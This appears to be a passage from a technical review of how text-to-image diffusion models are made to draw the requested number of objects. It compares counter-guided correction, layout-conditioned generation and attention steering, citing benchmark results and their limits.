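| QUOTA | 10.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

QUOTA did better than the other method in styles that neither had seen in training, but its errors were larger than those of a generator that always draws thirteen objects. Most of the improvement came when more objects were requested. For paintings of ten objects, the average error fell from 15.3 to 7.0, whereas for two objects it rose from 1.5 to 2.0. Training takes about two minutes per token. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the nested loops increase the computation needed for training, but say that generation afterwards needs no extra rounds.

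### A counter that supplies better gradients

*YOLO-Count* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the count token but replaced the counter. Density maps usually mark each object with a blurred spot of arbitrary size at its centre. Counters trained on such maps tend to overcount large objects, because one object can produce several overlapping spots.

YOLO-Count predicts a "cardinality map", as Zeng and colleagues call it. Each object contributes a total of 1 to the map, whatever its size, spread evenly over its pixels. An egg covering 400 pixels, for example, adds 1/400 to each. The estimated count is the sum over the map, and it changes smoothly with the picture. In one test on photographs of object types missing from its training data, YOLO-Count had an average error of 3.3, compared with 15.5 for CLIP-Count and 3.5 for CountGD, which isn't differentiable.

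To test generation, Zeng and colleagues asked SDXL-Turbo for 25, 50, 75 or 100 objects, far more than in the other tests. The program adjusted the token for up to 150 rounds per picture, stopping early if the error no longer fell. People then counted the objects by hand. YOLO-Count brought the number closer to the target than CLIP-Count did, both for kinds of object in its training data and for new ones. This result doesn't show how often a picture held exactly the requested number.

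Zeng and colleagues also tried to guide the generator with CountGD. Because CountGD has no count gradient, they instead used a loss that rewarded a high probability for the target number. The number of objects barely changed, and the pictures got worse.

### Turning a detector into a critic

Yoo, Russakovsky and Zhu (2025), in *D2D*, found a way to get a useful gradient from a detector. A detector proposes many boxes and gives each a raw score, z. It counts a box only if the score exceeds a threshold, τ. Replacing this abrupt cutoff with a steep S-shaped curve, σ, makes the count differentiable:

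soft count = Σ σ(β(z − τ))

With β = 300, σ is almost exactly 1 for a box clearly above the threshold and almost exactly 0 for one clearly below. But the curve is flat in both places, so the gradient almost vanishes just where the program needs it. Yoo and colleagues therefore multiplied each term by the box's distance from the threshold. When there are too many objects, the loss is

L = Σ σ(β(z − τ)) · (z − τ)

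Suppose a prompt asks for five cups and the detector counts seven. Each of the seven boxes adds its distance above the threshold to the loss, while boxes well below the threshold add almost nothing. The loss has a slope of 1 for each of the seven scores, so the correction pushes them all down, including those of good cups. The program stops once only five remain above the threshold. When there are too few objects, the signs reverse and the loss pushes the scores of weak boxes up.

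D2D uses the gradient to change the starting noise, which strongly affects the arrangement of objects. A small network transforms the noise, and D2D adds 80% of the network's output to 20% of the original noise. An additional penalty keeps the result close to ordinary random noise. D2D adjusts this network for up to 200 rounds on prompts with one kind of object, while the image generator and the detector stay fixed.

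On SDXL-Turbo with the detector OWLv2, D2D corrected 42% of the pictures that had too few objects and 40% of those that had too many. The count token of Zafar and colleagues corrected 25% and 13%, respectively. Only 73% of the pictures that started with the right number still had it after D2D, possibly because the transformation replaces most of the starting noise before the first correction.

Yoo and colleagues also measured exact accuracy for several methods on the same prompts, using CountGD to count. CoCoCount, released with CountGen, has 200 prompts for 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 or 10 objects. D2D-Small has 400 prompts for 1 to 10 objects, and D2D-Large has similar prompts for 11 to 20.

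| Method and base model | CoCoCount | D2D-Small | D2D-Large | Added time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting Guidance, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 28% → 28% | 17% → 17% | 2% → 2% | 27 s |
| Count token of Zafar and colleagues, SDXL-Turbo | 27% → 35% | 20% → 23% | 3% → 4% | 103 s |
| D2D, SDXL-Turbo | 27% → 56% | 20% → 44% | 3% → 10% | 22 s |

CountGen, which controls the positions of the objects instead, raised SDXL from 25% to 47% on CoCoCount. D2D also worked with a diffusion transformer, PixArt-DMD, raising it from 38% to 53%. On prompts with two kinds of object, each with its own number, D2D raised SDXL-Turbo only from 2% to 10%.

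The choice of counter explains much of D2D's lead. When Yoo and colleagues used RCC, CLIP-Count or a similar network to adjust the starting noise of SDXL-Turbo, accuracy on CoCoCount was only 38–40%, and with YOLO-Count it was 44%. OWLv2 with the plain soft count reached 32%, so the shape of the loss matters as well as the detector. The choice of counter may also be why CountGD failed for Zeng and colleagues, although they asked for many more objects.

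The extra computing time D2D needs, which Yoo and colleagues describe as minimal, is small only in comparison with the other methods. SDXL-Turbo makes a picture in 0.16 seconds, so it could make many new ones in the time D2D takes to correct one. Yoo and colleagues tested this alternative by generating 45 pictures for each CoCoCount prompt and using OWLv2 to select the best, which took as long as D2D. This search produced the right number of objects 54% of the time, compared with 59% for D2D. With 70 pictures per prompt on D2D-Small, the search reached 34% and D2D 41%. The gradient helps, but on CoCoCount, trying different starting noise and keeping the best result gives most of the same improvement.

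The search also does not require a one-step generator. Yoo and colleagues extended their critic to a model with many denoising steps, but correcting one picture of five cups took about seven minutes.

### Satisfying the counter without drawing the objects

The gradient lowers the counter's error, but it may do so by producing a picture that the counter miscounts rather than one with the right number of separate objects. Zafar and colleagues saw something close to this with InstaFlow, a weaker generator. Without a safeguard, a picture of oranges turned into a robot and frogs became purple, while the measured count was right. SDXL-Turbo did not have this problem, even without the safeguard. The safeguard they added is a penalty that applies when the picture no longer matches a caption such as "a photo of oranges", according to CLIP. It helps preserve the kind of object but doesn't check that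 the objects are separate.

D2D shows a similar trade-off between accuracy and image quality. Using only the transformed noise raised accuracy on CoCoCount from 55.5% to 62.5% but left patchy flaws in the pictures, so Yoo and colleagues kept 20% of the original noise and accepted the lower accuracy. They corrected the count with OWLv2 and scored it with CountGD, so that a picture OWLv2 had miscounted as correct would not automatically be scored as correct.

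Human counts are a better check. Yoo and colleagues had 22 volunteers count the objects in pictures made from 50 of the D2D-Small prompts, without telling them which method had made each picture.

| Method | Exact according to people | Exact according to CountGD |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 24% | 22% |
| Count token of Zafar and colleagues | 26% | 22% |
| Counting Guidance | 12% | 24% |
| D2D | 40% | 42% |

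The human counts support D2D's improvement, and the average error fell from 3.4 objects to 1.8. But with 50 pictures per method, the difference between 24% and 40% is only eight pictures. For Counting Guidance, CountGD marked twice as many pictures correct as people did, so even a separate counter can be misleading.

### Crowded pictures

Detectors undercount crowded pictures, which can also make a program add too many objects. If a picture has fifteen sheep and the detector finds twelve, a program aiming for fifteen will add three more. Zafar and colleagues noticed that their measured error stopped growing beyond ten objects and suspected that YOLO was failing there. They lowered the confidence threshold for detections, which reduced the error, and proposed adapting it to the requested count.

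Even with D2D's correction, only 10% of requests for 11 to 20 objects produced the right number. For 19 or 20 objects, the average error fell from 42.5 to 22.4, which is still more than the number requested. Sheep, cows and books were among the hardest objects, perhaps because they usually appear in large groups. Yoo and colleagues suggest making the objects larger during correction and adapting counters that estimate a total without finding each object. Such counters were more accurate than detectors on crowded photographs, but they did worse as critics, even for requests of 11 to 20 objects. A network that counts more accurately therefore doesn't necessarily provide a better gradient for correcting a picture.

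## Fixing the position of every object, 2023 to 2026

Corrections based on a counting network push the total number of objects up or down, but the image model still has to place each object. Layout methods set the positions first. A layout is a list of boxes or masks, one per object, that a layout-conditioned model receives together with the prompt. Given thirteen boxes, the model has to draw one egg in each box and none anywhere else, instead of having to reach a total of thirteen without set positions.

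That is an easier problem. What belongs in a patch near the edge of a bowl depends only on whether the patch lies inside a box, so local information is now enough, as it is for a colour. Eggs in neighbouring boxes may still merge, and extra eggs may appear outside the boxes.

### Boxes from a language model

*LLM-Grounded Diffusion* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2023) was developed partly because diffusion models had trouble producing the requested number of objects. A language model first turns the prompt into a layout of boxes with short captions, plus a separate caption for the background. The language model needs no extra training because its instructions include a few worked examples. A controller then steers an ordinary diffusion model to generate each captioned object in its box.

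For "thirteen eggs on a table", the language model might write thirteen lines such as "egg, 0.10, 0.55, 0.12, 0.15". The four values are the left edge, top edge, width and height of a box, as fractions of the picture. Before the image model starts, a simple program can count the lines and request a new list if there are only twelve.

The second stage needs an image model that can place objects in specified boxes. *GLIGEN* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds new layers to an existing text-to-image model. It freezes the original weights to preserve what the model has already learned, and trains only the added parts. A small network turns each box's caption and coordinates into one vector, or token. In the new layers, image positions attend to these tokens, and a learned gate controls how much of the result enters the image features.

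GLIGEN uses boxes to specify where objects belong, but nothing in its design prevents the image model from drawing objects elsewhere. This can cause extra objects when the boxes form a regular pattern. Yue and Vance found that when GLIGEN is given fourteen boxes from a 4 × 4 grid with two gaps, it often fills the gaps and draws sixteen objects. They also found that the later InstanceAssemble draws the correct number more often than GLIGEN.

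### Separate attention for each box

Xiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InstanceAssemble*, adapted the same idea to diffusion transformers. They found that letting every image token attend to every box's token worked poorly when objects were tiny or overlapped. Their model therefore handles each box by itself:

1. It describes the box by a grid of points inside it, and combines their coordinates with the encoded caption to make the box's token, much as GLIGEN does.
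2. It cuts out the image tokens that lie inside the box.
3. It runs joint attention on those image tokens and that one box's token, so nothing in the other boxes can interfere.
4. It puts the results back into the picture. Where boxes overlap, it averages them.

If m boxes cover a position p, the last step gives

h(p) = (1/m) · Σ hₖ(p)

where hₖ(p) is the result for box k. A position inside a single box takes that box's result unchanged. A position shared by two eggs receives an equal mixture of both, which leaves open which egg is in front.

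Each block first processes the whole prompt and picture in the usual way, then applies the layout. The layout step runs only during the first 30% of denoising, when most of the arrangement forms. The method adds 71 million parameters to SD3-Medium, which has about 2 billion.

Xiang and colleagues scored placement by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the requested box and the detected object's box, divided by the total area the two cover. A box of the requested size that is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width scores 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. On pictures averaging 3.8 objects, the SD3-Medium version scored 79% on average. On DenseLayout, a new test averaging 18.1 objects, it averaged 52%, compared with 47% for InstanceDiffusion, the best of the earlier methods tested, and 16% for CreatiLayout, which uses the same base model. The model carried over to these denser layouts even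 though it had trained only on layouts of about ten objects or fewer.

These scores measure placement, not how often a picture held the right number of objects. DenseLayout may also be an easy test. Xiang and colleagues took its layouts from pictures that FLUX.1-dev had generated, so an image model had already produced all of them without being given boxes. A planner could easily produce layouts that are less familiar to image models.

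Crowded layouts also take longer. On DenseLayout, the method took 13.4 seconds per picture with SD3-Medium, about 3.5 times as long as the base model. With FLUX.1-dev, where Xiang and colleagues adapted only eight blocks, it increased the time by 42%.

### Keeping neighbouring objects apart

*Be Yourself* (Dahary, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024) traced merged objects to the attention layers of Stable Diffusion. The queries for a hamster and a squirrel overlapped even when the model drew the animals in separate pictures. When it drew them together, the squirrel lost its distinctive ears and got the hamster's pink feet. Similar queries put similar weights on the prompt's tokens, so the two animals received much the same information.

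Self-attention mixed the objects further. In a picture of a crab and a frog, positions in one animal's eyes and legs attended to the eyes and legs of the other. Attending to similar patches helps a model remove noise and keep a picture coherent, but it also blends objects that should stay distinct. At worst, they fuse into a single larger object, which lowers the count.

Eggs should be more vulnerable to this attraction than a crab and a frog, because they look alike and share one noun. *Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024) gives separate evidence of the attraction. In pictures with two subjects, the average attention response per token was 0.117 for the other subject and 0.104 for the background. The gap was wider with three subjects, at 0.136 and 0.100.

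Dahary and colleagues' remedy, Bounded Attention, needs a box for each subject but no training. It adds a mask M to the attention scores:

A = softmax(QKᵀ + M)

Each entry of M is either 0, which leaves the attention score unchanged, or −∞, which makes the attention weight zero. Suppose a position in one egg puts 50% of its self-attention on its own egg, 30% on the neighbouring egg and 20% on the table. The mask removes the 30%, and the softmax rescales the rest to 71% and 29%. The egg can still blend into the table, but it no longer takes features from the neighbouring egg.

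A similar mask in cross-attention blocks the words that describe other subjects. It can separate a ginger kitten from a grey one, but not thirteen eggs that share the word "eggs", so self-attention has to separate those.

Masks prevent mixing, but they don't move objects into their boxes. During the early denoising steps, Bounded Attention also adjusts the noisy grid z to reduce a loss for each subject i:

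Lᵢ = 1 − inside / (inside + α · outside)

z ← z − β ∇ Σ Lᵢ²

Here "inside" is the subject's attention within its box, "outside" is its attention to the background, β is the step size, and α sets how heavily "outside" counts. If 60% of an egg's attention falls inside its box and α is 1, the loss is 0.4. A larger α discourages extra subjects from forming in the background. After these early steps, the program stops adjusting z and replaces the boxes with tighter outlines. It finds these outlines by grouping positions with similar self-attention, and updates them periodically.

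Dahary and colleagues tested the method on DrawBench with Stable Diffusion. Surplus objects lower precision, missing objects lower recall, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Counting precision | Counting recall | Counting F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Layout Guidance | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BoxDiff | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| MultiDiffusion | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
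| Bounded Attention | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Of the four methods that use layouts without training, only Bounded Attention raised recall above that of plain Stable Diffusion. This fits the idea that merging was causing objects to go missing. MultiDiffusion denoises each subject separately but still lost many of them when it combined the results.

None of these figures is an exact measure of accuracy, and the detector that produced them was trained on real photographs, which don't show mixed animals such as a squirrel with a hamster's feet. Dahary and colleagues therefore also asked 32 people to pick realistic pictures that matched the prompt and layout with no mixing between subjects. An estimated 72–95% of the pictures they picked came from Bounded Attention, depending on the competing method. Each prompt in that study named a pair of similar animals, so the results provide little evidence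 about requests for as many as thirteen objects.

### CountGen takes the layout from the model

In the methods above, the boxes come from a user or a planner, without reference to the layout the image model would produce on its own. Binyamin and colleagues designed CountGen to start from that layout and correct only its errors. CountGen works on SDXL in four steps.

**Finding features that distinguish objects.** Dahary and colleagues had shown that similar subjects have similar queries, which makes it hard to tell thirteen eggs apart using the model's internal features. CountGen relies on the one self-attention layer where Binyamin and colleagues found that each instance has distinct features about halfway through denoising. In that layer, two positions have similar features only if they are in the same egg, even when the eggs look identical.

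**Separating and counting.** CountGen runs SDXL up to that point and clusters the positions that belong to the requested kind of object. Each cluster counts as one object, and its positions form a mask of the object's rough shape and location. If the prompt asks for thirteen objects, eleven clusters means under-generation and fifteen means over-generation. This method needs no detector, so it avoids the problem detectors have with half-formed images. But if two eggs have already fused in the features, CountGen will count them as one.

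**Correcting the layout.** Surplus objects are easy to remove by deleting their masks. Adding a missing object is harder because its location and shape must be chosen. Binyamin and colleagues trained a network, ReLayout, to predict both from the layout of the existing objects. For a row of eggs, a sensible prediction would add an egg of similar size at either end of the row or in a gap.

**Drawing again.** A second pass generates the picture, using the corrected layout to guide denoising. The layout came from what SDXL was drawing in the first pass, so it depends on both the prompt and the seed. Most of it should therefore already suit the starting noise, and the guidance only has to create or suppress the objects that changed.

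Binyamin and colleagues tested CountGen on CoCoCount and on the counting prompts of T2I-CompBench, a broader benchmark. They report that it was much more accurate than existing methods on both.

Tests by other groups support this only in part. Yoo and colleagues found that CountGen nearly doubled SDXL's exact accuracy on CoCoCount. In *CountLoop*, Mondal, Nag and colleagues (2025) also found that accuracy rose from 25% with SDXL to 40% with CountGen on prompts drawn from the COCO photograph collection. On their T2I-CompBench prompts, however, CountGen produced the exact number only 2% of the time, compared with 25% for plain SDXL. Different prompts or settings could account for the conflict. Until someone explains it, CoCoCount is the better evidence that CountGen works, but it includes no prompts for more than ten objects.

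### Revising the layout in a loop

CountGen corrects the layout once, whereas CountLoop, by Mondal and colleagues, generates the image, has it checked, and revises the layout for another attempt. CountLoop is meant for requests of dozens of objects or more and also needs no training.

The planner is Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both text and pictures. It first writes a graph that lists each object's kind, position, size, depth and colour, and links objects by relations such as "left of". It then writes the boxes from this graph. Mondal and colleagues added the graph because language models that write boxes directly tend to line them up in rigid grids.

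To draw the layout, CountLoop uses GLIGEN's way of encoding boxes but adds the objects to a shared map of features one at a time, from the farthest to the nearest. If Aᵢ holds the features computed for object i and Fᵢ is the map so far, then

Fᵢ₊₁(x, y) = Aᵢ(x, y) inside box i, and Fᵢ(x, y) everywhere else

A nearer object thus replaces whatever is behind it, whereas InstanceAssemble would average the two. Replacement keeps the objects' features from mixing. Mondal and colleagues give an example of such mixing, a picture of 79 eggs that has eggs with the texture of stones. Processing objects separately can make those of one kind look mismatched, so another component passes the appearance of the objects already drawn to the next one.

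A second copy of Qwen3-VL then acts as critic. Grounding DINO counts the objects for it, because models like Qwen3-VL count crowded pictures badly, and another program rates the picture's appearance. The critic turns these results into written advice, which a language model uses to edit the graph, for example by adding an entry for a missing object or moving two overlapping objects apart. Most prompts need no more than three rounds.

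The main test, CountLoop-S, has 200 prompts, each for 30 to 200 objects of one kind. OWLv2 measured the average error, and CountGD++, a newer version of CountGD, measured exact accuracy. LMD is the language-model method of Lian and colleagues. 3DIS turns boxes into a depth map before generating the image.

| Method | Exact, COCO prompts | Exact, T2I-CompBench | Exact, CountLoop-S | Average error, CountLoop-S |
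|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 25% | 25% | 0% | 30.0 |
| FLUX | 55% | 55% | 4% | 17.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 55% | 55% | 4% | 17.3 |
| LMD | 10% | 2% | 5% | 16.6 |
| CountGen | 40% | 2% | 0% | 34.4 |
| 3DIS | 40% | 25% | 6% | 14.6 |
| CountLoop with Grounding DINO | 85% | 55% | 20% | 7.6 |
| CountLoop with CountGD++ | 85% | 70% | 29% | 5.3 |

CountLoop roughly halved the error of the best earlier method on large requests. In the bottom row, CountGD++ both guided the corrections and checked whether the count was exact, so the row above, which used different networks for these two steps, is a fairer measure. The percentages also look coarse. On the COCO prompts, eleven of the fourteen other methods that Mondal and colleagues tested scored exactly 40% or exactly 55%, so small differences in that column mean little.

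Boxes alone did not always improve the count. LMD was less accurate than plain SDXL on both sets of requests for small numbers of objects, although it came closer to the requested number on large ones. The 30 designers and artists who rated pictures for Mondal and colleagues also gave FLUX a higher mark for count (4.0 out of 5) than LMD (3.7) or CountGen (3.4). They gave CountLoop 4.6. The raters did not have to give a number for each picture, so these marks reflect their impression of the count.

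Removing parts of CountLoop shows where the improvement comes from. Without the planning graph, object-by-object drawing or the critic's revisions, the average error on CountLoop-S was 29.9. The graph alone reduced it to 15.0, object-by-object drawing alone to 14.4, and both together to 11.3. Adding the critic's revisions to both reduced it to 7.6. Adding the revisions to the graph alone left the error at 15.0, evidently because a better list of boxes is little help to a model that blends their contents.

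Mondal and colleagues also tried keeping the best of three pictures generated from different seeds, instead of revising. That gave 10.9, so the advice helped more than repetition did. But three attempts is a small search compared with the 45 or 70 that Yoo and colleagues allowed when they tested D2D.

CountLoop takes about 50 seconds to generate an image with 25 objects and about 150 seconds for one with 100, while FLUX and Qwen-Image take less than ten. Its accuracy also falls as the space for each object shrinks. In an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, 200 objects have an average of about 72 × 72 pixels each. With 200 objects, CountLoop's average error was 16.5 for large objects such as elephants and 26.5 for small ones such as buttons. Part of that difference may come from the detector, which is less reliable on small, crowded objects. CountLoop also has difficulty with people, and the failures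 Mondal and colleagues show include a prompt for 170 people in a farmers' market.

### When the boxes overlap

Much of the difficulty with crowded pictures comes from objects that overlap. According to *OverLayBench* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, layout-conditioned models control position and number fairly well but stop producing distinct objects when boxes overlap. *OverLay++* (2026) reports that on the easiest of the benchmark's three levels, GLIGEN's intersection over union was 61% for whole boxes but only 36% on the measure specific to overlaps.

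In *Learning to Generate Multiple Objects from Dense and Occluded Layouts*, Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026) call the failure "instance ownership collapse". The picture may look plausible, but no one can tell which object a given patch belongs to. They identify two causes, one in the attention and one in the training.

Ngo and colleagues address the problem Dahary and colleagues described, that tokens from overlapping objects interact freely in attention. They add a bias to the attention scores that strengthens links between tokens in the same region and weakens links between objects. The bias is soft, so lowering a score by 2 multiplies its unnormalized weight by e⁻², or about 0.14, whereas Bounded Attention's mask sets the score to −∞ and removes the link altogether. The difference matters when boxes overlap, because a shared patch lies inside both and a hard rule based only on the boxes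 cannot determine which object the patch belongs to.

The training problem arises because the usual loss averages the error over the whole picture, so an object contributes in proportion to its visible area. If one egg shows 2,000 pixels and another, mostly hidden behind it, shows 100, the hidden egg has a twentieth of the influence. Omitting it barely raises the loss, although omitting either egg makes the count wrong by one. Ngo and colleagues therefore give an object more weight the more of it is hidden. Measuring how much is hidden requires amodal masks, which outline an object's full shape, including the part out of sight.

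Ngo and colleagues report that the two changes substantially improve counts and prevent merging without lowering image quality. Dense scenes remain hard, however. According to the benchmark-listing site Wizwand, their method is 58% accurate on CoCoCount but only about 15% accurate on 1,000 pictures from OverlapDepth-45K, the researchers' own collection of overlapping scenes.

Other work from 2026 supports both parts of the diagnosis. Of the changes *OcclusionFormer* (2026) tested in its model, letting all objects attend to one another again lowered scores on overlapping layouts the most. Training without full shapes also made the model worse. *OverLay++* introduced a training set of densely overlapping scenes and found that models trained on it learned such layouts faster and followed them more closely.

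### What an imposed layout costs

A planner may arrange objects unnaturally. Mondal and colleagues attribute the grid-like arrangements of language-model planners to the way these models write one box after another. They also warn that their own strong layout guidance tends to give objects standard poses, which reduces variety. Boxes can also be too strict for objects that touch. Dahary and colleagues found that the models trained on boxes could not draw a penguin riding a bear, and attributed this to training on perfectly fitted boxes.

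The layout can also conflict with the starting noise. Dahary and colleagues acknowledge that Bounded Attention works only when the seed and the layout match well. If the noise tends to produce an object on the left but the box is on the right, the guidance has to be strong. In their tests of an earlier method, strong guidance gave animals a cartoonish texture or made one lose its face. They suggested making a suitable seed by adding noise to a picture of the layout. CountGen reduces the conflict by keeping most of the model's own arrangement, and some later methods derive the layout from the noise.

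The methods also differ in which component does the counting. In LMD, the language model turns "thirteen" into thirteen boxes. In CountGen, a program outside SDXL compares the number of clusters with the request. In CountLoop, the planner counts at the start and a detector checks the result. When Mondal and colleagues removed the detector and the appearance score, leaving Qwen3-VL to judge the pictures alone, the average error rose from 7.6 to 29.6, about the same as with no method.

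Someone who just wants a picture of thirteen eggs has no reason to mind that the image model is given a box for each one. But a correct picture then doesn't show that the model knows what "thirteen" means, because the picture would come out the same if the model had never learned it. Failures are more informative. If the model is given thirteen boxes and draws eleven eggs, it has not misread the number, so the fault must lie in how it places objects or keeps them apart.

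## Steering attention and the number word during sampling, 2025 to 2026

Between August 2025 and March 2026, three groups tried to correct the count without using boxes or training a new network. CountCluster reshapes the attention map of the object's noun, CountSteer shifts the image features that attend to the text, and ATHENA amplifies the number word's effect on the predicted noise. All three steer at most the first ten denoising steps, because their developers believe the number of objects is largely settled early.

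### What an attention map reveals about the count

The cross-attention map for a noun is brightest where the model is forming that object. Lee, Lee and Lee (2025), in *CountCluster*, gave SDXL the prompt "A photo of four lemons" with three different seeds. They compared the finished picture with the map for "lemons" at the start of a 50-step run, after five steps and after ten.

With one seed, the map had too many bright regions and the picture had too many lemons. With another, the regions ran together and some lemons merged, leaving too few. The third seed gave four distinct regions and four lemons. These examples make it plausible that the early map predicts the final count, but Lee and colleagues do not report how often it does.

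Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, found that the number of objects became predictable later. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture using only the internal activations of SD3.5-M partway through denoising. After 6 of 28 steps, it answered questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint nearly as well as it did later, but its accuracy on the number of objects rose sharply only between steps 13 and 21. These questions concerned details the prompt had left open, so the timing might differ for requested counts.

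The two findings can both be right. Yue and Vance found in three models that number words act in the first steps, but steering at that stage can affect a count that only becomes final later. For example, two half-formed lemons that touch after ten steps may still separate or fuse.

The number word also has an attention map, but it is harder to interpret. In *When Numbers Speak*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these maps in the video model Wan2.1. Nouns, verbs and adjectives had strong, localized maps, while number words had faint, spread-out ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the model connects number words only weakly to the picture. However, "four" doesn't describe any particular place in the picture, so even a model that counted perfectly might spread its attention to the word evenly. The vector for "lemons" may also carry some of the meaning of "four".

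NUMINA, the correction method in the same work, therefore gets the count from self-attention rather than from the number word's map. It first searches for a head (one of the parallel attention operations in a layer) that separates neighbouring objects, which most heads blurred together. It then uses the noun's map to identify which regions belong to the requested kind of object. Like CountGen, NUMINA adds or removes regions and generates again. It improved counting accuracy by up to 7.4% on requests for one to eight objects.

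### CountCluster gives each object one peak

CountCluster turns the lemon observation into a correction. A small program extracts the noun and the requested count, k, from the prompt. During the first ten steps, it then works on the noun's attention map as follows:

1. It smooths the map, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and ignores positions below a threshold τ of 0.3.
2. It takes the brightest position as the first centre. It then goes down the ranking and accepts a position only if it lies at least H/k from every centre already chosen, where H is the width of the map. It stops at k centres.
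3. It assigns each remaining position to the nearest centre, which divides the bright area into k clusters.
4. It compares each cluster with an ideal single peak and adjusts the noisy grid to reduce the difference.

On a map 32 positions wide, the centres for four lemons must be at least 8 positions apart, and those for ten lemons at least 3.2. Without this rule, two centres could land on the same lemon.

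The ideal peak for a cluster with centre μ and radius r is a Gaussian, or bell curve:

P(x) = exp(−‖x − μ‖² / 2σ²), with σ² = r² / (−2 log τ)

This choice of σ makes the target 1 at the centre, about 0.74 halfway out and exactly 0.3 at the edge. The target therefore has one maximum per cluster, which should discourage a second lemon from forming there. If Qᵢ is the actual attention in cluster i, the loss and the update are

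L = (1/√k) · Σ D(Pᵢ ‖ Qᵢ)

z ← z − α ∇L

Here z is the noisy grid, α is the step size, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The program repeats the update at the first step until the loss falls below 0.2, and at the end of the ten steps until the loss reaches 0.15.

Lee and colleagues tested requests for two to ten objects of each of 19 kinds, with ten seeds per request, for a total of 1,710 pictures per method. They counted the objects with CountGD.

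| Method and base model | Exact accuracy | Mean absolute error | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 23.5% | 2.2 | 5.9 s |
| Counting Guidance | 23.6% | 2.3 | 21.3 s |
| CountCluster, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 41.9% | 1.2 | 7.0 s |
| SDXL | 27.3% | 4.4 | 13.3 s |
| Count token of Zafar and colleagues | 26.9% | 1.7 | 9.1 s |
| CountGen | 44.8% | 1.5 | 88.0 s |
| CountCluster, SDXL | 63.3% | 0.8 | 31.0 s |

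CountGen ran across four graphics processors, which slowed it down, and the time for the count token excludes more than three minutes of training. CountCluster's lead in accuracy is large but depends on details of its design. Without the minimum distance between centres, accuracy with SDXL fell to 47%. Dividing the loss by k instead of √k weakened the correction for larger requests and lowered accuracy to 44%.

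CountCluster did especially well with four and nine objects. Lee and colleagues attribute this to 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 grids, which make the attention peaks easy to separate in a square picture. The other methods also did relatively well with nine, which supports the same explanation for FLUX.1-pro's unexpectedly good score at nine on GeckoNum.

These results are better evidence than the lemon maps that the early state of the picture influences the final count, because CountCluster changed that state and the counts changed with it. They don't show that attention itself determines the count, because CountCluster changes the noisy grid and uses the attention map only as a measurement. *Mitigating Noise-Induced Layout Priors for Object Counting in Diffusion Models* treats early cross-attention as reflecting a layout that comes from the starting noise.

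CountCluster reads "four" from the prompt and looks for four peaks, so it would apply the same correction even if the number word had no effect on the model. In this respect it resembles the layout methods, except that the positions come from the model's own attention. Sepehri, Mehradfar and colleagues (2026) argue in *ATHENA* that CountCluster assumes well-separated objects in uncluttered scenes and gets worse when objects overlap. They did not include it in their experiments, and Lee and colleagues measured its accuracy only on plain prompts such as "a photo of six dogs".

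### CountSteer looks for a sign of success

Boo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *CountSteer*, asked whether Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an internal signal of its own counting errors. They used 600 short prompts, such as "three cats", split equally among requests for one, two, three and four objects. They stopped at four because the model almost always failed at higher counts. For 400 of the prompts, they generated pictures and sorted them by hand into correct and incorrect, trying new seeds until each group had 200.

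For every picture, Boo and colleagues saved the cross-attention queries, which set each position's attention weights, during the first ten of 50 steps. When they plotted the distributions, the queries from pictures with correct and incorrect counts occupied separable regions. They concluded that the model is "implicitly aware" of whether its count is right but fails to use this information.

To exploit the difference, they averaged the queries in each group, separately for each step and each block of the network. If μ₁ is the average for correct pictures and μ₀ the average for incorrect ones, the steering vector is

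s = μ₁ − μ₀

While generating a new picture, the program replaces each query h with

h′ = h + αs

α = 100 · cos(s, δ) · (1 − e⁻ᵈ), with δ = μ₁ − h and d = ‖δ‖ / ‖s‖

The vector δ points from the current query to the average for correct pictures. If s points in roughly the opposite direction to δ, the cosine is negative and the shift reverses. The last factor reduces the shift for queries already close to the average. With a cosine of 0.1 and d = 2, α is about 8.6, so the query moves by about 8.6 times the average difference between the two groups. Boo and colleagues included the factor of 100 because the shifts were otherwise too small to correct anything.

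In a test with 100 pictures, exact accuracy rose from 50% to 54%, and the mean absolute error fell from 1.13 to 0.94. LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about pictures, counted the objects. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell slightly from 31.0 to 30.4.

The difference of four percentage points amounts to four pictures. If the two sets came from independent seeds, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. Boo and colleagues also show cases where the steering added extra objects or made a correct count wrong.

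### Knowledge of the count, or a sign of an easy picture?

Even if the gain is real, it is unclear what the steering vector represents. Boo and colleagues averaged over requests for one, two, three and four objects, so the vector can't represent a particular number. At most it represents success, which can have causes that have little to do with counting.

One possible reason for the difference between the averages is that the correct and incorrect groups contain different requests. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces the right number of objects more often when asked for one than for four, and Boo and colleagues describe balancing the two groups overall, but not within each requested count. If the correct group contained more requests for one object, part of the difference would come from comparing pictures of one object with pictures of several. The correct group may also contain more objects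 with a compact shape that the model draws well.

Picture quality could also explain why queries separate correct counts from incorrect ones, even if the queries contain no specific information about number. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes small networks that score a picture from activations after about a fifth of the steps, when the activations already show its coarse structure. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports similar predictions for several models. On FLUX, the rank correlation between predicted and actual quality reached 0.79 by step 10. Pictures with low predicted scores tended to have wrong attributes or missing objects, and missing objects also make the count wrong.

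Some of the pictures favour Boo and colleagues' interpretation. The same procedure adds objects to some pictures and removes them from others, as one would expect if it moved each picture toward its own target. But Boo and colleagues chose these examples, and a procedure that made objects more distinct could have the same effect by removing duplicates in one picture and separating merged objects in another.

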